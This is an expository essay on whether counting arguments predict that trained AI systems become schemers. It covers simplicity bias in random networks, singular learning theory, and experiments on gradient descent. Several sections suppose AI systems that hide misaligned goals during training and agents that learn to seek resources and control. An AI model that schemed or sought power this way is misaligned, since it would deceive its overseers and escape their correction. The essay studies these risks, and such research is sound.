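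Hubinger conceded that program length is a badly wrong measure for neural networks in some respects. He argued that any useful measure must at least predict that networks generalize, which a uniform measure over functions does not. This is a good reason to discard the uniform measure, but it doesn't show that program length should replace it.

### How many rivals outweigh one short program

The same weights show what a large number of possible goals is worth. Suppose one program pursues the intended goal, and N rival programs pursue other goals and do equally well in training. If each rival is c bits longer than the intended program, the odds in favor of the rivals are

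N × 2^(−c).

With a million rivals, the odds in their favor are about 1,000 to 1 if c is 10, roughly even if c is 20, and about 1 to 1,000 if c is 30, as in the earlier comparison of 100-bit and 130-bit programs. If the intended goal is so complicated that the rivals are shorter, c is negative and their advantage grows. With c at −10, they would be favored by about a billion to one.

In a later discussion of the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explained why he expects length to favor the rivals. "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness". A program could stop at the shorter version and take as its goal whatever is in the next bit of memory, such as aardvarks or abacuses. Counting goals and measuring simplicity then amount to the same thing, because a short specification leaves details open that can be filled in many ways.

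Byrnes assumes that the system is already a capable planner that understands its situation. Without that assumption, the overfitting objection would seem to apply again. For such a system, as for Hubinger's Pascals, almost any goal leads to the right answers in training. The planner needs memory for its planning ability only once and can then work out the right answers from whichever goal it has, while a lookup table needs memory for every training example. So the parallel between schemers and overfitting networks fails if the system is already such a planner.

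If it isn't, Byrnes agrees that counting arguments provide "negligible evidence" of doom. Like Carlsmith and Hubinger, he accepts that the extra computation schemers need makes them somewhat less likely. His argument works only if the goal is separate enough from the planner to vary freely, which Belrose and Pope deny, and if SGD doesn't change the goal while the planner develops.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, noticed a further assumption in a similar calculation by Hubinger, that there was only one non-scheming program. A capable model might represent many things that track reward almost perfectly, and any of them could be a non-scheming goal. If there are M such programs, the odds become (N/M) × 2^(−c). With a million schemers, a thousand non-schemers and c = 10, the odds are about even. Hubinger agreed that he had left this out for simplicity.

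### From programs to parameters

Greenblatt read Hubinger's talk about Christs and Pascals as a rough attempt to compare shares of a network's parameter space. On that reading, "only one Christ" cannot be literally true. If we swap two units in a layer, along with their connections, the parameters change but the function stays the same. A layer with a thousand units can be rearranged in about 10^2,567 ways. These rearrangements multiply the Pascals as well, so they don't favor either side, but they make the number of goals a poor guide to the number of parameter settings.

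The AI researcher Alex Turner drew the stricter conclusion in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), which grew out of a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. Turner thinks the basic error is counting functions. A repaired argument would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming, including the number of ways to implement each function, and he says nobody has done this. One reader replied that the people best known for counting arguments had never meant to count functions. Turner points out in the essay that Hubinger himself says we don't understand parameter space well enough to count there. So Turner gives the existing arguments almost no weight, while Hubinger thinks calculations with programs are still useful as crude models.

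Turner's claim is also narrower than his title. It covers models that learn to predict text and then receive light training on human feedback. He leaves out systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously, which are closer to the systems Carlsmith's 25 percent estimate is about.

Belrose accepts a measure over parameters if it is the probability distribution from which engineers draw a network's starting parameters. She would not call an argument based on this distribution a counting argument, because it uses a known feature of how people train networks instead of an assumption made in ignorance. She allows that this might be a dispute about words.

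The exchange under the 2026 post ended on nearly the same point. A commenter argued that friendly goals get a tiny share under almost any measure that isn't built to favor them. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments", because it assumes some way of weighing the measures themselves. The author also drew a comparison with biology. Only a vanishing fraction of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs quite easily.

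The commenter didn't think the count settles the matter either. He made up numbers to illustrate this, giving a random superintelligent network a one in 10^9,999 chance of being friendly and supposing that training might raise it to about one in two. He wrote that "almost all the work" lies in finding out how training changes the distribution. The author conceded that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers train these systems.

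Both sides therefore accept that the reliability of a count depends on the measure it uses, but they disagree about which measure training follows. The distribution of starting parameters is the easiest candidate to study, because researchers can draw random parameters from it and see which functions the networks compute without training them.

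## Theory of why random weights give simple functions

Before any training, networks with random parameters compute some functions far more often than others. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies this through the *parameter-function map*, which takes each setting of the parameters to the function the network computes. P(f) is the probability that random parameters compute the function f. It is the function's share of parameter space, weighted by how likely the starting parameters are to fall in each region.

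P(f) is easiest to measure when a network gives yes-or-no answers to a finite list of inputs. If the outputs vary continuously, a single exact function usually has zero volume. Researchers then use the learning coefficient, which describes how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as they allow less error.

### Why complex functions are rare

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a limit that applies to many kinds of map, from the folding of RNA molecules to a model of financial trading. For a network, it is

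P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) − b)

where ≲ means "at most about". K(f) is the complexity of f. Ideally this would be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces f, but no algorithm can compute that in general. Researchers therefore write out the function's answers to all inputs as a string of zeros and ones, and estimate how far the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm could shorten it. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. The first sets how steeply the limit falls as complexity rises, and the second, which is about zero by default, shifts the whole limit. If a is 1 and b is 0, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit.

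The limit holds because any likely function has a short description, so a function without one must be unlikely. A short program can describe the network's architecture, run through every parameter setting a computer can represent, and list each resulting function with its probability. Given this list, a standard code can identify any function on it using about 1 + log₂(1/P(f)) bits. A function produced by one in 1,024 settings therefore needs about 11 bits beyond the program. The program would take impractically long to run, but only its length counts toward the description.

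The argument requires the map to be simple. Dingle and colleagues also built a map that breaks this condition. It multiplies strings of 32 bits by a table of random ones and minus ones and keeps only the signs of the results. Over half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1 percent of the outputs, but these common outputs were not especially simple, because they reflected the details of the table. A network's architecture is much easier to describe than such a table.

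The limit on a function's probability is only an upper one, so likely functions must be simple, but simple functions need not be likely. If the random settings were programs for a general-purpose computer, there would be a lower limit too, because a short program is a likely string of random bits. But a network's parameters are not a program of this kind, and a function that takes one line of code may need a very rare combination of weights. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats having many simple but improbable outputs as a sign of simplicity bias. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, outputs far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs can't have much probability in total, but the function a designer wants could still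 be one of them.

The limit also leaves open whether a network is biased at all. If every function had the same tiny probability, none would exceed it.

### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for the bias in a network small enough to sample thoroughly. It had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The units were ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions. The network can compute almost all of them.

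The experiment sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, although a sample of this size would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions were equally likely. All the frequent ones had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The r-th most frequent function had a probability of about 1/(89r). If this pattern holds for every possible function, the most common is about 39 orders of magnitude more likely than the rarest. Ten billion samples can show only about ten of those orders directly, so the rest is extrapolation.

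Drawing the parameters from a different distribution made very little difference. Probability also fell with complexity when the researchers measured complexity by the length of the shortest logical formula for the function. They then sampled the labels that a larger image network with random parameters gave to 1,000 photos. Probability again fell with complexity, this time using a measure based on how often small changes to an image change its label.

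### What mathematicians can prove about the bias

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proved that the bias exists in one of the simplest networks, the perceptron. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. With n inputs of 0 or 1, it outputs 1 for some number t of the 2^n possible input combinations. If each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−n).

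The proof is easy to follow with two inputs. Suppose the first weight is the larger in size. If both weights are positive, every combination except (0, 0) gets a 1, so t is 3. If only the first is positive, t is 2. If only the second is positive, t is 1, and if neither is, t is 0. The four combinations of signs are equally likely, so the four values of t are too.

Many functions have t near the middle of its range, but only one has t = 0, the function that always answers 0. With seven inputs, that function therefore gets the full 1/128 probability of t = 0, whereas a uniform choice among all functions would give it 1/2^128. Mingard and colleagues call functions that give nearly the same answer everywhere "low-entropy", and they proved that adding ReLU layers to a very wide network strengthens the bias towards them.

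De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, measured simplicity by how much of an input must change before the answer does. For very wide ReLU networks with random weights and n-bit inputs, they proved that the nearest input with a different answer is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bit flips away, which is about five flips for 1,000 bits. In simulations, flipping bits at random changed the answer only after about a third of the bits had been flipped. For a function chosen uniformly at random, the nearest input with a different answer is on average one flip away, and random flipping changes the answer after an average of two flips.

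These proofs also give an example of a simple but unlikely function. The parity function outputs whether the number of ones in the input is odd, which takes a line or two of code. But flipping any bit changes its output, so its probability under random weights is exponentially small in n.

Teney and Hartmann (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found that untrained networks are biased towards simple functions because of particular components, including ReLUs, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalization (which rescales the numbers inside a layer). With other components, they could build networks biased towards any chosen level of complexity. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, get their simplicity bias from the same components.

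### From P(f) to test error

The PAC-Bayes theorem (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") connects P(f) to performance on new examples. Suppose a function is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs. It gets m randomly drawn training examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). So when we discard every function that doesn't fit the training data, functions that are wrong at least this often keep, on average, at most e^(−εm) of their prior probability.

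Now let P(U) be the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the data, which is also the chance that random parameters would fit them. If P(U) is much larger than e^(−εm), most of the surviving probability must belong to functions with errors below ε. This happens once ε is somewhat larger than ln(1/P(U))/m. In the exact version that Valle Pérez and colleagues use, ε is the average error of functions drawn from the posterior, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples,

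−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

The true function always fits the data, so P(U) is at least as large as the true function's own probability. If that probability is 2^(−100), then 10,000 examples are enough to guarantee an average error below 1 percent with 99 percent confidence. Under a uniform prior over yes-or-no functions, each new example halves P(U), so the theorem never guarantees an error below one half, which is what guessing achieves.

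To use the theorem, we need to know that the true function is not too improbable, which an upper limit on P(f) can't establish. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower limit on P(f) for functions that a narrow network could compute. The paper calls the narrow network the teacher and the wide, random one the student.

Suppose the teacher has 100 inputs and 5 hidden units, and the student has the same inputs and 1,000 hidden units. Ignoring threshold terms, the student has 101,000 weights. To copy the teacher, 5 of the student's hidden units need the teacher's 500 incoming and 5 outgoing weights, and the other 995 outgoing weights must be zero. The remaining 99,500 weights can be anything, because they feed hidden units whose outgoing weights are zero. If each weight takes one of 256 values, a random student matches the teacher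 with a probability of at least 256^(−1,500), or 2^(−12,000). A function that required an exact value for every weight would have a probability of 2^(−808,000).

By Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem, about 83,000 examples are then enough to be 99 percent confident that a random student that fits them will be wrong on less than a tenth of new inputs. Widening the student changes this number little, because each extra hidden unit adds 101 weights but only one of them needs a particular value for the student to match the teacher. The theorem assumes that a narrow teacher exists, which nobody can guarantee for a real task.

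Both theorems concern networks drawn at random from those that fit the data. Whether SGD finds similar networks is a separate question for experiments. The theorems also cover only new inputs from the same source as the training examples, because the factor (1 − ε)^m is correct only if ε measures errors on that source. If all the examples in the nineteen-number world came from the inputs 4, 8 and 11, then f(x) = x and the rigged cubic would both have an ε of zero. A schemer that behaves perfectly in every situation from the training source also has an ε of zero, so PAC-Bayes provides no evidence against it.

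### Weakening the bias

Valle Pérez and colleagues could not easily change how strongly their ReLU networks favored simple functions, so some other property might have explained why networks generalize. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, avoided this problem by using tanh units, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve. In these networks, a wider spread of starting weights weakens the preference for simple functions.

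The networks had ten layers of 40 units and again took seven inputs of 0 or 1. Each network trained on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations until it made no mistakes, and was then tested on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 8 did much worse on the test than those with a standard deviation of 1. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

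Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. It still failed because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. A prior proportional to 2^(−K) just cancels this growth, so simple and complex functions get similar total shares of the probability, and the outcome then depends on the data. If the prior falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the total share grows by a factor of 2^10, or about a thousand, with every additional 100 bits of complexity, so complex functions get almost all of the probability.

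This makes the experiment good evidence that the bias matters for generalization, at least in small networks. The researchers found that widening the spread of starting weights also raised test error on handwritten digits and small photos. But the more strongly biased networks most often settled on a function simpler than the target. Whether the simple rule is the intended one depends on the task. Mingard and colleagues also expect that, in large language models, preferences from the training method matter as well as the bias at the start.

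### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. An interpreter written in one general-purpose language can run programs written in another, so the shortest programs for the same function in two languages differ in length by at most the length of an interpreter. This difference is negligible for very long programs, but it can be larger than the programs being compared. For any function, however patternless, someone could design a language with a one-letter command for it, just as "grue" is a basic word for Goodman's imagined speakers.

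Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language, because one can always choose a language that gives the most likely possibilities the shortest descriptions. The claim that networks favor simple functions is therefore informative only if researchers choose the measure of simplicity before they look at the probabilities. The experiments with Lempel-Ziv complexity meet this condition. Still, a function can be simple by one measure and complex by another. Parity, for example, can be computed by a short program but is highly sensitive to small changes in its input.

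The best-known attempt at a universal standard is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It gives every program a prior weight of about 2^(−length), as Hubinger's count does. It then predicts with a weighted average of all the programs, shifting weight towards those that have predicted well. Under a standard measure of loss, its total loss on any sequence exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most about the length of that predictor's program in bits. So in the long run it learns any pattern a computer can generate.

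Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that this helps to explain real learning systems. One reason is an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any method that a computer can run, we can build a sequence of zeros and ones by always choosing a next digit to which the method assigns a probability of at most 50 percent. A computer can generate this sequence, but the method never learns to predict it. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because no computer can run it, and any practical approximation loses the guarantee of learning every computable pattern.

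Sterkenburg also argues that the method succeeds in the long run because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, not because it favors simple ones. It would succeed whichever hypotheses got the most weight. He adds that calling a learning system an approximation to Solomonoff induction means little, because any computable system counts as one under some choice of language. He applies this to the 2025 experiments. He finds it interesting that a network's prior resembles a compression algorithm, but sees no use in treating that prior as a stand-in for a universal one. He would rather ask which kinds of data the bias suits and which it doesn't.

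Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity is not absolute, and propose measuring it relative to the information someone already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but anyone with an Internet connection can download it with a short command, and the title is enough for someone who knows the play by heart. They formalize this by giving Solomonoff's imaginary computer a store of background information that its programs can consult. The store can include every language the user knows, so the computer's own language hardly matters.

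They then prove that, apart from a small constant, another method can outperform this one only to the extent that the other method's code contains information about the data that the store lacks. In the nineteen-number world, a method that chooses f(x) = x after one observation is easy to write. To choose the rigged cubic before it has all three observations, a method would need those observations built into its code.

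This answers the objection about language better than the one about computability, since no computer can run the new method either. The guarantee is only that no available method would do much better, and they could all do badly. The new method also makes simplicity depend on what the learner starts with. An untrained network may start with little more than some basic computing operations. A network that has already learned from a large body of text carries much of that information in its weights, so a rule that was complex for the untrained network could be simple for this one.

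Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias in parameter space favors all short programs. Parity appears to be a counterexample for wide ReLU networks with random weights. As the inputs get longer, the program for parity barely grows, but the probability that random weights compute it shrinks exponentially.

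## Singular learning theory and the volume of good solutions

P(f) is of little use for language models, because their outputs vary continuously, so researchers need the learning coefficient instead. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades.

### Flat directions

In classical statistical models, different parameter settings give different predictions. One setting is best, and the loss rises around it in every direction, like the inside of a bowl. Neural networks are *singular*, which in practice means that many settings compute the same function and the loss is flat in some directions.

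Swapping two hidden units gives a separate parameter setting that computes the same function, but the theory depends more on gradual changes that preserve the function. In a ReLU network, we can multiply all the weights into a unit by any positive number and divide the weights out of it by the same number without changing any output. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. The best settings therefore form curves and surfaces along which the loss is constant.

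Levine illustrates this with the loss a²b², where the parameters a and b lie between −1 and 1. The loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the best settings form a cross. The bowl-shaped loss a² + b² is zero only at the center, where both parameters are zero.

Suppose we accept any setting with a loss of at most 0.0001. For the cross, the product ab must lie between −0.01 and 0.01, which is true of about 5.6 percent of the square. For the bowl, the setting must lie within 0.01 of the center, which is true of about 0.008 percent. If we make the allowed loss a hundred times smaller, the bowl's share shrinks a hundredfold, but the cross's share shrinks only about sevenfold, to 0.8 percent.

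Watanabe proved that for small errors ε the volume of good settings follows

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the *learning coefficient*, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. The bowl has λ = 1 and m = 1. The cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, so in classical models the coefficient is just half the number of parameters. In a singular model it can be much smaller, and a smaller coefficient means that good settings are more plentiful.

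Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply the definition to the neighborhood of a single solution, so that we can compare solutions the same network might reach. They describe the coefficient, λ, as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters precisely enough to halve an already small error. Halving the error leaves about a thousandth of the volume when λ is 10 and about a millionth when λ is 20.

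### Fit against volume

Watanabe's main result concerns a Bayesian learner, which updates a prior over all parameter settings as data come in. After n samples, the posterior probability of the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is known as the free energy and

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

L is the solution's average loss on the samples, and the logarithm is natural. A region is less probable if it fits badly or contains few good settings. The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log n, including the effect of the prior.

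If two solutions have the same loss and coefficients λ of 10 and 20, the odds in favor of the first are n^10, where n is the number of samples. That is 10^30 to one with a thousand samples and 10^60 to one with a million. So if two solutions fit equally well, more data of the same kind only increase the advantage of the one with the smaller coefficient. At a million samples, each extra unit of λ lowers a solution's odds about as much as 20 extra bits of program length do in Hubinger's count of programs.

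Suppose that the first solution's loss is higher by 0.001. It remains more probable as long as 0.001n is less than 10 log n, which holds up to about 117,000 samples. At 10,000 samples the odds are roughly 10^36 to one in its favor, but at a million they are about 10^374 to one against it. Watanabe compares such reversals to phase transitions in physics, such as freezing.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) bases an argument about AI safety on this trade-off. Most methods for making AI systems behave well work by choosing the training data. Suppose developers write thousands of pages of instructions and examples, and only the intended behavior achieves the lowest possible loss on them. A simpler shortcut that breaks some of the rules could still have a higher posterior probability, because the data are finite. This happens when the shortcut's λ is lower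 than that of the intended behavior by more than n/log n times the shortcut's extra loss.

This matters most for rare situations, since they add little to the average loss. If a shortcut lowers λ by 10 but adds one unit of loss in one case per million, it remains favoured until about 190 million samples, by which time the data contain about 190 of the cases it gets wrong. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues do not estimate the reduction in λ or the extra loss for any real system, so their argument shows that a shortcut can be favoured over a complete specification, but not how often this happens. They also suggest that compressing a network to run on a phone or a robot could make the problem worse, since compression trades some accuracy for lower complexity.

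### Measuring the coefficient in trained networks

Mathematicians can work out λ by hand only for small or unusually simple models. For anything larger, Lau and colleagues estimate it by disturbing a trained network and seeing how much its loss rises. Starting from the trained parameters, a program takes many small steps. Each combines a gradient step on a random batch of data, some random noise, and a pull back towards the starting point. The program weakens the gradient by a factor of log n, so that the parameters can wander further. The estimate is

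λ ≈ (n / log n) × (average loss along the way − loss at the start).

With a million samples, n/log n is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives a learning coefficient of about 72. If the solution has many flat directions, most random moves away from it barely raise the loss, and the estimate is low.

The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. These networks only multiply their input by one matrix after another, and they are the most realistic networks for which mathematicians know the true coefficient. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. Nobody knows the true coefficients for this kind of network, so the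 estimates are mainly useful for comparing similar networks.

In language models, researchers mostly use these methods to find internal parts and see when they form. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, studied a model with three million parameters and 16 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. For each head, they measured how freely its weights could vary without raising the loss, and how this changed when they made a particular piece of text count slightly more. One of the main patterns linked repeated phrases to the "induction circuit", a group of heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it.

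To test the link, Wang and Murfet retrained the model with different weights on the words the measurements had picked out. When they gave these words no weight, the circuit barely formed. When they doubled or quadrupled the weight, it formed sooner. According to Levine, related methods have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a model with more than a billion parameters. These structures help the model predict text. Comparing the coefficient of a well-intentioned system with that of a schemer would require examples of both that fit the same data.

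### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

Carlsmith's argument is about systems that learn from reward, which Watanabe's formula does not cover. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to these systems. It replaces the loss with *regret*, the amount by which a policy's average reward falls short of the most any policy could earn, and treats each whole episode as one sample. After n episodes, a policy with regret G gets a weight proportional to e^(−nG). The method also uses episodes from earlier versions of the agent, correcting for how likely the current version would be to act in the same way.

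Elliott and colleagues proved that the free energy around a policy is then approximately nG + λ log n. The proof assumes that no episode can yield more reward than the best policy yields on average from the same starting point. This holds, for example, if the environment has no randomness and the network can represent a best policy. For suboptimal policies, the theorem needs a further condition, which has to be checked in each case.

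The formula implies that a more complex policy can replace a simpler one with higher regret as episodes accumulate. Elliott and colleagues looked for this pattern in ordinary training, using a mouse that searches for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid and earns more the sooner it reaches it. In the run they show, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes, though the setting they report works out at 40 percent, and in a random cell in the rest.

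The mouse learned in three stages. At first it moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it still headed for the top-left corner, but went through the cheese if it could on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change, and the estimated learning coefficient rose. Over 25 runs, the coefficient averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

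For these 25 runs, Elliott and colleagues chose the settings that most often produced both changes. When the cheese was placed randomly more often, or the mouse gave more weight to later rewards, some runs skipped the middle stage. Still, the coefficient rose in the order the theory predicts, which was not built into the training.

If training had stopped early, the mouse would have kept heading for the corner, even though the intended policy earned more reward on the training episodes. Elliott and colleagues suggest that a simpler policy may be the best choice for the amount of data so far, whereas people usually blame this kind of result on a poor training method or too little computing power. If Elliott and colleagues are right, further training could abruptly change the agent's behavior.

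They also apply the idea to more capable agents. An agent that trains in many environments could learn a separate strategy for each, or it could learn to acquire resources and control in all of them. The second policy might get slightly less reward but be much simpler, and so have a higher posterior probability. Training could then produce dangerous behavior for a reason that does not depend on counting goals. The gridworld provides no evidence on whether seeking power is simpler, because the mouse could acquire only cheese.

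### The gap between Bayesian learning and SGD

A Bayesian learner weighs all parameter settings at once, whereas SGD follows a single path from a random start. Nobody has proved that SGD tends to end up where the posterior is concentrated. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis, and Elliott and colleagues leave open exactly how SGD relates to the posterior.

Levine poses the missing link as a problem for mathematicians, called "Opposing staircases", and proposes starting with deep linear networks. When such a network starts from small weights, it learns the strongest relationship in the data first, then the next strongest, and so on. The loss falls in steps, with long plateaus between them. The problem is to show that the learning coefficient rises in steps as the loss falls.

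The problem is hard even to state precisely. On a plateau, the network is close to a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions. The standard definition of the local coefficient requires a point that no nearby setting improves on, because otherwise the volume of settings that do at least as well never shrinks to zero. A proof that the quantity rises therefore needs a definition that works at saddle points.

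Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to an experiment with transformers that learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input. SGD first approached a general solution with a low estimated coefficient, then moved to one with a higher coefficient that had memorized the training problems. The posterior would shift in the same order as n grows. The simpler solution worked better on new problems, but longer training led the network away from it. In the mouse example, the simpler solution was the shortcut, so a low coefficient can go with either a shortcut or a solution people would want.

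The formula is also exact only in the limit of infinite data. According to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the formula's errors could be enormous for a network with many parameters and a realistic amount of data, perhaps exponentially large in the number of parameters. Daniel Murfet, one of the theory's main proponents, considers this an empirical question and says the formula has worked surprisingly well with fairly small samples. It is not yet known whether it does so for large language models.

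### Whether a small coefficient means a simple function

Joar Skalse, who had worked on the bias of random networks towards simple functions, makes a different objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), which is that a small learning coefficient need not go with a simple function. Skalse does not think the difference between SGD and Bayesian learning is serious.

Skalse's example is a machine with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree four or less. The higher the power of x, the more parameters the machine multiplies together to get its coefficient. Skalse argues that this machine would favor a complicated polynomial over a simple one that fits equally well. Murfet was not sure about the specific polynomials, but agreed that such machines are possible. We could build one in which f(x) = x requires fifty exactly tuned weights and the rigged cubic from the nineteen-number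 world requires only two, with all other weights free. The straight line would have a learning coefficient of 25, and the cubic would have a learning coefficient of 1.

Skalse concludes that singular learning theory cannot explain why neural networks generalize, because generalization depends on which functions take up a lot of parameter space. If we also assume that simple functions take up more of it, that assumption explains generalization without the theory. Skalse adds that classical learning theory already explains why learners generalize when data are unlimited.

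Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam replied in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the coefficient does depend on the map from parameters to predictions, as well as on the prior and the data. The polynomial machine gives an odd result because its map is odd. This correction is fair, but Skalse's main point still holds, since Watanabe's theorems apply to odd maps too.

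Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, but conceded that it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on the data people give them. For now, Murfet sees the theory's value in explaining sudden changes during training and the structures that emerge. Skalse agreed that it could be useful there.

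Skalse also accepts that low coefficients and simple functions probably do go together in real neural networks. A commenter sketched one reason why. If a network with three hidden units could have produced the data, a network with four has a spare unit. The spare unit's weights can vary, or work can gradually shift to it from another unit, without changing the network's output. If the data require all four units, these flat directions disappear. This resembles the argument by Buzaglo and colleagues about narrow teachers and wide students, and it also depends on "simple" meaning "computable by a narrow network". But the coefficient belongs to a parameter setting, and different settings with different coefficients can implement the same function. In the last stage of the mouse's training, the estimated coefficient gradually fell while the mouse's behavior hardly changed.

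### Two rules for brackets

Even if SGD followed the posterior and low coefficients meant simple functions, the result would still concern the training data. Watanabe also proved that a Bayesian learner's average error on new samples is about λ/n, but only for samples from the same source as the training data. Levine points out that the theory doesn't imply that the solution with the smallest coefficient is the intended one rather than a shortcut that works on the training distribution and fails elsewhere.

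Wang and Murfet studied a task in which two rules fit the training data perfectly. A transformer reads a string of brackets and has to say whether they are correctly nested. The training data leave out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so the network can learn either the nesting rule or a rule that only counts brackets. The omitted strings show which rule a network has learned, because it accepts them only if it counts.

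The researchers measured how each training example affected each rule's learning coefficient, and used the results to design new examples. One set contained strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject these strings, so the strings give no direct evidence about which rule is right. But they raised the nesting rule's coefficient and left the counting rule's almost unchanged.

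Wang and Murfet then trained 100 networks on each version of the data. With the original data, the networks correctly rejected 31 percent of the omitted strings on average, and most had learned to count. With the new strings added, all 100 learned to count, and the average rejection rate fell to 0.4 percent. A second set of strings, designed to make counting harder, raised the rate to about 50 percent. Unexpectedly, it did so by lowering both coefficients, the nesting rule's more than the counting rule's.

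This is better evidence of practical relevance than the argument about specifications and shortcuts, because the researchers used the coefficients to choose data that changed behavior on strings the networks had never seen. But they needed trained examples of both rules to make the measurements. Developers who worry about a disposition that appears only in unfamiliar situations may not have an example of it, or know to look for one.

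Wang and Murfet take the result as evidence that SGD behaves like the posterior. The networks trained on the original data fit this interpretation less well, because some learned the nesting rule and others the counting rule. If two solutions have equal loss, a difference of 1 in their coefficients gives odds of a thousand to one in favor of the lower coefficient, even with only a thousand samples. Nearly all networks drawn from the posterior would therefore have followed the same rule, unless the two coefficients were almost equal or the terms missing from the formula were large.

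## Experiments on whether gradient descent follows volume

Researchers can test the link between SGD and the posterior directly by training many networks on the same data and counting how often each function comes up. They then compare these counts with how often random weights that fit the data compute the same functions. If the two match, the share of parameter space that a kind of behavior occupies predicts how often training will produce it, and Turner's repaired counting argument would need only a measurement of volume. If they don't, we also need to know which solutions SGD prefers.

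### Bad solutions close to good ones

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the photos in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Such labels have no pattern, so a network can only memorize them. Ordinary networks still learned the assigned label of every training photo. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) describes the extra computation this took as moderate. So a network that generalizes when the labels are true can also memorize.

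Even when the training labels are true, a network can fit them and still generalize badly. Huang, Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks by adding a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out images. According to Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, these "poisoned" networks got nearly all the training images right but less than 53 percent of the test images, where guessing would get 50 percent. Networks trained with ordinary SGD got 98.5 percent. The poisoned networks were also usually close in parameter space to the good ones.

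So something keeps ordinary training away from these solutions. Solutions that generalize well might fill far more of parameter space, which would be a property of the architecture. Or SGD might be biased toward them, in which case random weights that fit the training data should generalize much worse than trained ones.

### A million trained networks

Mingard and colleagues compared the two on handwritten digits. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones. They defined a "function" as the list of answers a network gives to 100 test images, so there were 2^100 possible functions, or about 10^30.

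Mingard and colleagues measured what SGD does by training the network a million times from new random weights, stopping each run once it made no training mistakes, and counting how often each list of answers came up. They could not get the same counts for random weights by sampling them directly, because almost no random network fits 10,000 images, so they used an approximation. When layers are very wide, the outputs of a random network follow a Gaussian process, a bell-shaped distribution over functions. They used standard formulas to restrict this distribution to functions that fit the training data, then drew a million samples from the result.

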